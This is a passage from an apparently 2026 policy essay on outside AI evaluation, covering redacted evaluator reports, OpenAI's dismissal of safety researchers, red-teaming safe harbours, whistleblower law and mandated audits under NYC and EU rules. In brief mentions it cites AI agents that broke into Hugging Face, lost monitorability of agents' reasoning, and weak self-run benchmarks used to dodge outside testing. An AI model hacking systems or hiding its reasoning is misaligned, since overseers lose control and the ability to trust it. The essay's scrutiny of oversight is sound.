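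METR also had to protect Anthropic's secrets in its own review. It reworded one objection to reveal less about how training had changed between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Readers of the published version still learn that the changes may be too large for the older model's good behaviour to provide much reassurance about the newer one. The redaction worked about as well as one can, because it kept METR's conclusion and withheld only how large the changes were.

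The four criteria apply only to text that a developer writes and then removes. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions from METR in private, and METR did not consider whether the public should have seen the answers. In one case, Anthropic had reported that the model was less likely than its predecessors to refuse to help with AI safety research. METR objected that this meant little without an explanation of the cause. METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained the cause privately, so readers do not know what the explanation was.

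Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in the research-automation report that METR reviewed in May. But that report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including its internal monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this out. A developer could therefore avoid redactions, and look very open, by leaving sensitive material out of the report. An evaluator could prevent this by applying the same four criteria to everything it relied on.

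### What each side asked for in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators working inside AI companies should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". Neither statement settled how much evidence the evaluators could publish. A company could let an evaluator announce that a model was dangerous but remove the evidence readers would need to check the claim.

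Evaluators and other researchers answered with an open letter on 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 200 researchers had signed by the following month, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of AI. They set five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent, have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No payment should depend on what they find.
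- Companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise, and encourage them to say where their conclusions differ.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and evidence, along with the terms of their access, and to speak to the company's board without a filter.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding should survive such conclusions.
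- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do similar work, including private conversations with staff.

The signatories accepted redactions to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. They wanted a time limit on redaction so that a company could not delay a report indefinitely. But the letter doesn't specify who decides whether an interest is "critical", and most disagreements would be about that. Some of the signatories lead or work for evaluation organisations and would benefit from these terms. Others, such as Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, hold university posts.

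The negotiations that followed were private until Reuters reported on them in October. Two people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic told Reuters that this was not an accurate description of all its discussions with evaluators, which is not a full denial. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publication decisions. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

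Neither reply rules out that the companies had asked for more a few days earlier. Reuters relied on anonymous sources for the companies' demands, but it had seen contract wording that gave developers control over confidential information. The companies' public promises and their first offers may have come from different people, since a chief executive can promise independence before the legal department has worked out what that involves.

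In its March and May reviews, METR said it wanted publication review to cover only redactions, with no general veto. Anthropic met this request on 15 October, when it gave up its veto over what the METR staff working inside the company publish. After the Frontier Risk Report, METR also called for clearer standards on what a company must disclose to the assessor and to the public. It has also published a proposal for telling the public more about the risk that developers lose control of their most advanced systems.

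### Do the developers' reasons justify the control?

According to Reuters, the companies feared that evaluators working on their premises could take secrets to rivals. Evaluators do face security threats, and METR disclosed two incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes its precautions, which include six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

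Control over the published report does little to prevent this kind of leak. An evaluator who wanted to give a training method to a rival would not publish it first, and a thief would steal the notes whether or not the developer had approved the final text. Two other measures under discussion address the problem more directly. One would have company employees watch the evaluators at work, but staff may be less candid in front of a colleague. The other would bar anyone from working inside two AI companies at once, but this would make comparisons between companies harder in a field with few qualified people.

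Anthropic wanted to approve new evaluators' reports while they learned how its models worked and established a working relationship. A newcomer is more likely to misunderstand the data or reveal a secret by accident. But a developer can correct misunderstandings with a right to comment and remove secrets with a right to redact. Approval also lets it block a report that is accurate and contains no secrets. New evaluators are the ones who most need a second invitation, so they may learn to write what the company will approve. If Anthropic needs this power for a first report, it could agree to give it up after that.

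Trade secrets are a better reason to limit what evaluators publish, and harder to deal with. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. The clearest example came on 5 November, when METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

After studying Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of help from AI. If that continued, dangerous abilities could arrive much sooner than governments expected. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The redactions also limited how METR could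 present its more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the missing material included an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the process.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He admitted that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could have shown other developers how to go faster, which would have worsened the risks that concerned METR.

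The roadmap argument is serious, because a method for speeding up AI research could harm much more than Anthropic's profits. But the same details would help readers judge whether the acceleration will continue. Acceleration from a single improvement that Anthropic can't repeat may soon fade, while an improvement that builds on itself would be much more worrying. Readers of METR's March review had to take its word about five passages that hardly affected the argument, but in November they had to take much of the argument itself on trust.

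The redacted evidence might have made METR's estimate more convincing or less so, and it was not necessarily bad news about Anthropic's safety. One sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much", and people who accepted the estimate could not check it either.

Trust is a particularly poor substitute for evidence in a young field. An accountant can certify a company's books without publishing every invoice, because accountants broadly agree on how to check them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, pointed out that nothing similar exists for the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra wrote that companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider can cleanly verify, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring the risk. Researchers need to see one another's evidence to develop such methods, so heavy redaction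 also delays the standards that would make confidential audits more credible.

Some information should almost always be publishable. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, asks evaluators to explain what they measured, how, and why that was appropriate, and to give enough context for readers to judge how far the results apply. A developer can usually let evaluators publish this without revealing how it trains its models.

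Other people can still check an evaluator's evidence when it is too secret to publish. Anthropic could let a second evaluator read METR's full report and publish whether it agreed, which would fit the open letter's call for several evaluators who share their differences. Giving evaluators unfiltered access to the board would also get the evidence to people who could slow the company down, without revealing it to a competitor. Redactions could also expire. A method that gives Anthropic a lead in November 2026 may be common knowledge a year later, and outsiders could then check whether METR had been right.

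## When do relations turn hostile, and who is protected?

Besides redacting a report, a company facing unwelcome scrutiny can shut out a researcher, sue a critic or dismiss an employee. Each of these actions usually has one target, but other people who do similar work see what happened and wonder whether they could be next.

The least visible measure a developer can take against an evaluator is not to invite them back. The developer doesn't have to give a reason, so other evaluators have to guess what caused the offence, and cautious ones may avoid several subjects that would have been safe. The other measures leave more of a public record, and the early cases come from social media.

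### Suspensions, a lawsuit and subpoenas

In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and other researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory. Volunteers for their project installed a browser extension that copied the political advertisements they saw. Facebook had told the team to stop in October 2020. It said the extension collected data without permission, and that disabling the accounts was in line with a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer regulator. Two days after the suspensions became public, an FTC official wrote to Facebook that the order did not bar exceptions for good-faith research.

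The suspensions also cut the team off from Facebook's official tools for studying advertisements and popular posts. Edelson said that more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who had been getting Facebook data through the project also lost access to it. The accounts were still disabled when Edelson testified to Congress that September.

In July 2023, X Corp., which owns the former Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published critical reports about hate speech on the platform. X alleged that the centre had scraped the platform and used another organisation's login to reach data held by an analysis company. It sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising, and later sued the organisation that owned the login too. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the centre for its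 speech, and X appealed.

A lawsuit can discourage research even if the company loses. The small grant behind the Volkswagen road tests would not have paid for much federal litigation. In November 2023, Reuters reported on a survey of researchers in which most respondents feared that X would sue them. Respondents had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies, but fear of a lawsuit explains only part of this, because X had also restricted access to its data.

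In 2025, during a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, one of its founders, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project. A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, and it can be sent to people who are not parties to the case. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the nonprofits' campaigns. That was a fair question to put to Encode, which had filed a court brief supporting part of Musk's case, but OpenAI also asked for Encode's communications about SB 53, a Californian AI safety bill that Encode had supported. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said that Musk was not involved with the organisation and that it would not hand over documents. The founder of the Midas Project, Tyler Johnston, said his organisation then had trouble getting insurance.

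None of these groups was an evaluator working inside a company by agreement. An evaluator with a contract has less reason to fear being accused of scraping, but more reason to fear being accused of breaching confidentiality, because it knows the company's secrets.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

If a company disciplines its staff, evaluators may keep their access but find employees unwilling to talk to them. In the week of 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

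A month earlier, The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to an outside researcher. A week later, OpenAI called all three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

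Balesni said that the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three people who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt denied leaking confidential information to The Information. METR has since hired him.

The three gave different accounts of what OpenAI told them:

- Korbak said that the company cited the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that Indian Express (2026) reproduced. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.
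- Balesni said that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. As KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports, he took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied.
- Wang said that the reason she received was access to an executive's email, which had nothing to do with evaluators. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she said that its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it.

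On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied being the source of the leak and said they had not dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that Wang had opened one sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. They also said OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

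OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express printed in full. It said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. It also said the decisions were not about raising safety concerns, and that it does not dismiss people for raising them. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken the rules more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

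### What remains unknown

Nobody disputes that Korbak's job included talking to METR, that Korbak used Signal with Greenblatt, or that Wang could see an executive's inbox. OpenAI says it agrees with the recommendations in the letter. But in its October statements it did not say what information the three had mishandled, who had received it, or which policies they had broken.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, so its complaint must have been about something else.

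Both sides could be partly right. Employees working quickly on an unprecedented investigation may have broken a rule about communication channels, and managers may have enforced it more strictly against colleagues who had become a nuisance. Checking how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal with outsiders could help show whether it enforced the rule evenly. The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle, because they could have shown whether the researchers had shared secrets.

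There is some evidence that OpenAI tolerated dissent. Mowshowitz records that shortly before the dismissals, Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy to be allowed to say so. But OpenAI has faced similar accusations before. In 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety, for allegedly leaking confidential information, The Decoder reported. Aschenbrenner said he had earlier been officially warned for sharing a memo about the company's security with its board, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*.

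Aschenbrenner also said that OpenAI had told him explicitly why it dismissed him, and the explanation made the company look worse. A company aware of this may prefer to be vague about a dismissal, whether or not it had a good reason for it. Protecting former employees' privacy is another reason to say little.

The vagueness may matter more than the motive to people who still work at OpenAI. If they knew that a colleague had sent a secret design to an outsider, they could avoid doing the same and keep talking to METR. If they know only that the person who talked to METR is gone, the safest course is to say less. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups, but he has an obvious interest in the dispute, and there is no independent measure of how many feel that way.

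The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as a pretext to end its work with METR. Instead, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators in November. But Mowshowitz reported that all three researchers saw the terms as a retreat from Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access. Balesni wrote that in his last week at the company, outside evaluators were still negotiating for small improvements.

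One of the new agreements also bars Apollo Research from publishing information based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can tell readers so. This protects OpenAI if a remark is misunderstood, but an employee who reveals something embarrassing can't be sure the public will ever learn of it.

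### Safe harbour for outside researchers

In 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed protection for researchers who test public AI products without an invitation. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The paper describes a problem with companies' terms of service. To measure how often a chatbot gives instructions for making a weapon, a researcher has to ask for them, perhaps thousands of times, and the company's systems may treat the requests as an attempt to make a weapon.

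Around the end of 2023, the artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney's image generator could produce near copies of film stills. The company suspended his account, then suspended the new one he opened.

Under the legal half of the proposal, companies would promise not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow the company's rules for reporting problems. The technical half would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension, which is harder because a criminal could also claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let trusted universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers in advance, or at least offer a transparent way to appeal suspensions. More than 300 people signed an open letter in support.

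Companies have adopted parts of the legal half more readily than the technical half. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta already had some protection for people who report security flaws. But Longpre and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic and Meta kept sole discretion over whether someone had acted in good faith, so researchers had to trust the judgement of the company they were criticising. The usual definition of a security flaw also left out many problems that safety researchers look for, such as biased or dangerous answers.

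Anthropic and OpenAI have since paid selected testers to find ways around their safeguards. These programmes give participants permission to attack a model, but on the company's terms. OpenAI's programmes for biological risks, for example, have required a non-disclosure agreement. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such programmes for many companies, published standard safe-harbour wording for AI research that its clients can adopt. Someone who tests a model uninvited and wants to publish the result still has much less protection than an invited tester.

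Even full adoption of safe harbours would not have helped much in the OpenAI dispute. A safe harbour protects people who test a product from outside. It doesn't give them access to an unreleased model, oblige a developer to invite an evaluator back, or protect employees. The evaluators' open letter of September 2026 asked companies not to retaliate against evaluators, but it didn't cover employees either.

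### What whistleblower law covers

Contracts once kept many AI employees quiet. When Daniel Kokotajlo was leaving OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. It said it had cancelled such terms for all current and former employees in May 2024 (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff*, 2024).

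Employees who are free to speak may still lose their jobs for doing so. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, offers some protection, but three conditions limit it.

SB 53's new protections depend first on the employee's job. They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who happens to find a problem may not qualify, nor may a contractor. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

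To be protected, the employee must also reasonably believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic" risk. Sayidali and colleagues give the threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A misleading answer to an evaluator might be serious without meeting either test.

For evaluators, the most important condition is who receives the information. SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or certain colleagues who can investigate, but not reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. Suppose an employee discovers that the company removed fifty damaging transcripts before giving the rest to an evaluator. If the other conditions hold, the law protects the employee for telling the attorney general, but not for telling the evaluator.

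SB 53 makes it easier for dismissed employees to prove retaliation. The employee must first show that their report was protected and that it contributed to the dismissal. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Citing a breach of trust in general terms would probably not be enough.

Federal law has a similar gap. Protections for private-sector employees mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and many dangerous things an AI company might do are legal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would also protect warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would cover contractors and former employees. Grassley tried to hurry it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according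 to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

The bill as introduced protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company. It would protect an employee who went to the government after an evaluator's visit, but not one who only gave the evaluator frank answers. Congress could close this gap by adding approved evaluators to the list. Someone would have to decide which evaluators qualify, because otherwise an employee could pass secrets to someone at a rival company and claim it was part of an evaluation.

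### Can a company keep its secrets and still let staff talk?

Companies need to be able to dismiss people who leak. A new model design may be worth billions of dollars, and a leaked one could help less careful developers catch up. Evaluators also benefit when companies enforce confidentiality, because OpenAI would show METR's contacts less if it believed that anything they saw might reach a competitor. Before the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little.

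This is a good argument for punishing leaks but a poor one for leaving employees unsure what counts as a leak. Employees who have to guess will usually tell the evaluator too little and occasionally too much. Clear rules would reduce both mistakes.

In its October 2026 agreement with METR, Anthropic said that its employees should share information with METR, except in certain categories such as model architectures. Employees are therefore expected to answer METR's questions by default, and one who refuses can cite an excluded category. OpenAI could publish a similar list of exceptions, along with the names of the evaluators its rules cover and the dates on which the rules changed. The dates would matter in a dispute about conduct that people considered normal a month earlier.

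Employees and evaluators also need an approved channel that saves their messages, because a permanent record can clear an employee of a false accusation. Korbak defended disappearing messages as basic security practice, and they do protect secrets if someone steals a phone. If managers can read the saved messages whenever they like, employees will be guarded about what they write. The evaluator could hold the record instead and release the relevant part only when there is a specific allegation of a leak.

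A named security officer could promise to answer borderline questions within a working day. An employee who follows the answer should be protected even if the officer is wrong. The evaluator should be able to see how many questions the officer refused, because frequent refusals may reveal more about the company's openness than its published policy does.

An employee in regular contact with evaluators should also get any accusation in writing, with a chance to reply before dismissal. The company could suspend the employee's access in the meantime to prevent a real leaker from taking more. If the evidence is too sensitive to publish, an arbitrator could examine it in private and announce only which rule the employee had broken. Under this process, OpenAI's remaining staff would have known whether the company had dismissed their colleagues for sharing a secret, using the wrong app, or something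 else.

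## What do companies do when the law requires an audit?

Almost every evaluation described so far took place because an AI developer agreed to it. A law could take that choice away. Two laws already require independent audits of other kinds of software, New York City's for hiring tools and the European Union's for the largest online platforms. Companies have found ways to satisfy the wording of both laws, or to avoid being covered by them, while revealing little about how their software treats people.

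### Hiring tools in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, covers software that employers use to screen people for jobs and promotions. An employer must commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one.

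The audit must report an "impact ratio" for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 80 of the men and 45 of the women for interviews. The selection rate is 40% for men and 30% for women, so the women's impact ratio is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 has complied and can keep using the tool, although the published ratio gives rejected applicants some evidence for a lawsuit under other laws.

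Employers and auditors have some choice in how the number is produced. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an employer may exclude some historical data, such as particular periods, if it discloses this. The rules also let auditors decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino describe software that their audit firm built to automate the process, and list data reliability among the problems they met.

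The employer also decides whether the law covers its tool. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which the city's rules define narrowly. A tool counts if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer whose recruiters give the score the same weight as an applicant's experience can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply. It doesn't have to register or explain that decision, and outsiders can't see how much weight the recruiters give the score.

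In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 373 employers with no audit report, some were probably ignoring a law that applied to them, but others may have used no screening software or decided that the law didn't cover their tool. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

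Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 could give its recruiters a little more say, decide that the law no longer covered its tool, and publish nothing, much like the managers in Dye's model who withhold bad news.

Auditors also found the law frustrating. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in the audits. The interviewees described great difficulty getting data from employers and tool vendors, and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Groves and colleagues also found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so much that most companies considered theirs exempt.

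The city did little to test those exemptions. The New York State Comptroller examined enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city's consumer agency had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, and that the comptroller's staff found 17 it had missed. The agency struggled most with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Applicants often didn't know that software had screened them, so they could do little to help. The agency has since promised to improve.

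Even the comptroller could call the 17 cases only potential violations. To prove one, the city would have to show that the employer used a tool and that the tool carried enough weight in its decisions. This would be much easier if every large employer had to declare each year whether it used screening software and why it thought the law did or didn't apply. Failing to file would then be a violation in itself, and the city could check declarations against employers' records.

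### Audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is much clearer about who must have an audit. It applies its strictest duties to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has formally designated. These companies' duties include handling reports of illegal content, publishing data on their moderation, and assessing and reducing "systemic risks" such as harm to children or to elections.

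Article 37, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires a company to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The company chooses the auditor but must give it all relevant data, let it into the company's premises and answer its questions. An auditor can't take a fee that depends on the result, serve the same company for more than ten years in a row, or sell it related services in the year before or after the audit. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The company then has a month to say how it will follow any recommendations, or why it won't.

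On paper, these terms are better than any AI evaluator has had. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, produced 17 of the first 19 audits, published in late 2024. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) records that every audit except the one on Wikipedia contained negative conclusions. In the second round, a year later, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion.

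However, most opinions on individual duties were positive. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that the positive share rose from 72% in the first round to 79% in the second, while the negative share fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG, which audits some of these platforms, calls this steady improvement. But the percentages exclude every duty on which the auditor reached no conclusion, and those were often the most contentious.

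The second-round results also varied a great deal with the kind of duty:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people promptly what happened to their report of illegal content, and how to appeal | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Keep the documents behind the risk assessment | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
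| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors were willing to fail a platform for sending notices late or leaving out how to appeal, because they could check these things. They seldom failed one for misjudging its risks, which is more serious but has no agreed measure. A platform that wants good audit results will therefore focus on deadlines and record-keeping, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured work predicts. This can still do some good. The share of negative audit opinions on the public ad archives that platforms must keep fell from roughly 63% to 19% in a year, and outsiders can check whether such an archive works.

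### What the auditors would not judge

An auditor checking whether a company acted "promptly" has to decide what the word means. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY's report on Facebook mostly copied out the legal text and added Facebook's own definition where one existed. EY had agreed in its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, not to give opinions on legal interpretation. Facebook had decided, for example, that a user "frequently" posts illegal content after seven infringements in a year, and that the penalty is a 24-hour block. Holznagel considers this very lenient. An audit on these terms mainly checks whether the company follows its own reading of the law, although publishing that reading at least lets regulators object to it.

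The auditors did little testing of their own. The DSA requires platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, and campaigners had complained that Facebook's version did not stay switched on. EY's report did not mention the problem. In its audit of YouTube, EY gave no opinion on how the platform's algorithmic systems were designed or run, on the grounds that algorithms may contain biases and errors. Holznagel responds that such errors are a reason to examine the systems more closely. Zornetta (2026) examined all 19 first-round reports and also found significant problems in how auditors checked platforms' claims about transparency.

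The largest gaps appeared where the Commission was already investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties because of these investigations, and KPMG skipped six of TikTok's. The auditors argued that the Commission might hold important evidence they had not seen. An industry group that the big firms belong to had recommended this approach. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that the firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

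The argument about unseen evidence is weak because no auditor has all the evidence. An auditor could state what it examined and what it concluded from that. EY also reported that Facebook cooperated fully with its work.

FTI Consulting audited X in the first round and gave negative opinions on its risk management, even though the Commission had already opened proceedings against X in December 2023. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, advertising and moderation affected systemic risks. X told FTI that a separate assessment of data-related risks existed, but never provided it.

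X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation as a reason. It then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the industry group, and BDO withheld judgement on everything the Commission was investigating. According to KPMG's analysis, X's second audit contained no negative opinion on any individual duty, but BDO gave a negative opinion overall because so many investigations were open. On 5 December 2025, soon after that round of reports, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking its transparency duties.

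Companies that change auditors aren't always looking for a gentler one. AliExpress, the Chinese marketplace, also changed firms, using KPMG in the first round and FTI in the 2026 round. FTI wrote that AliExpress had not shown that its measures against illegal and counterfeit goods worked well enough. AliExpress had rated the risk of fraud on its site as "very low" (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

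Elsewhere the third round repeated the earlier pattern. KPMG again declined to judge several of TikTok's duties, including the protection of minors, and Deloitte left out seven areas in its audit of the fashion retailer Shein. After three rounds, a platform can still get through an audit fairly easily by writing its own definitions, keeping good records and choosing an auditor that avoids difficult judgements. If the Commission opens an investigation, the auditor may give no opinion on that subject.

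OpenAI will soon have one of these audits. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties. These include the yearly audit, with fines of up to 6% of global revenue for breaking the rules, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. But *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function. The auditors will have no reason to examine an unreleased model or the agents that OpenAI runs internally, so such an audit would not have covered the systems that broke into Hugging Face.

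### The EU's rules for advanced AI

A separate EU law, the AI Act, covers those models more directly once a developer puts them on the European market. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods and to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't require an outsider to do any of this.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) provides for outside evaluators. It is a voluntary document that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that doesn't sign must still satisfy Article 55, but can try to do so in its own way.

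Under the safety chapter, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, with two exceptions. A developer doesn't need them if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has been through a full risk assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared. It also doesn't need them if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days.

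The first exception makes sense for small updates, since repeating every test on a nearly identical model would waste evaluators' time. To use it, the developer has to show that the new model scores at most negligibly higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, and that the developer knows of no other change likely to raise the risk. A new flagship model usually won't qualify. But the developer can run the benchmarks itself, and a weak effort to bring out the new model's abilities produces the low score that the exception requires.

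A developer could easily use the second exception, even for a flagship model. It could publish a call for evaluators, offer a short testing period and restrictive terms on publication, and wait 20 business days. If the best evaluators declined, it could report that it had found nobody suitable. It would then have to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable, but it would make that decision itself.

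Unlike an employer in New York, however, a signatory can't stay silent. It must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, and if it used no outside evaluator, it must explain in the report which exception applied and why. The AI Office could notice if the same developer kept failing to find an evaluator, but the public might not, because signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

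Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the Act against these developers. It can demand documents and information, and if those are insufficient it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. Article 92 lets it request access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including the source code. It can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine developers for refusing access or giving misleading answers.

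Unlike METR, the Commission's experts wouldn't need an invitation. But the Act doesn't require the Commission to evaluate any particular model on any schedule. Until the Commission evaluates its model, a developer can meet these provisions by keeping its paperwork in order. When a request comes, the easiest lawful response is to answer exactly what the Commission asked and volunteer nothing. Volkswagen's regulators got past that sort of response because they already knew from the road tests what to ask about. The Commission will have trouble asking good questions about unreleased models unless it has information from evaluators, employees or accidents.

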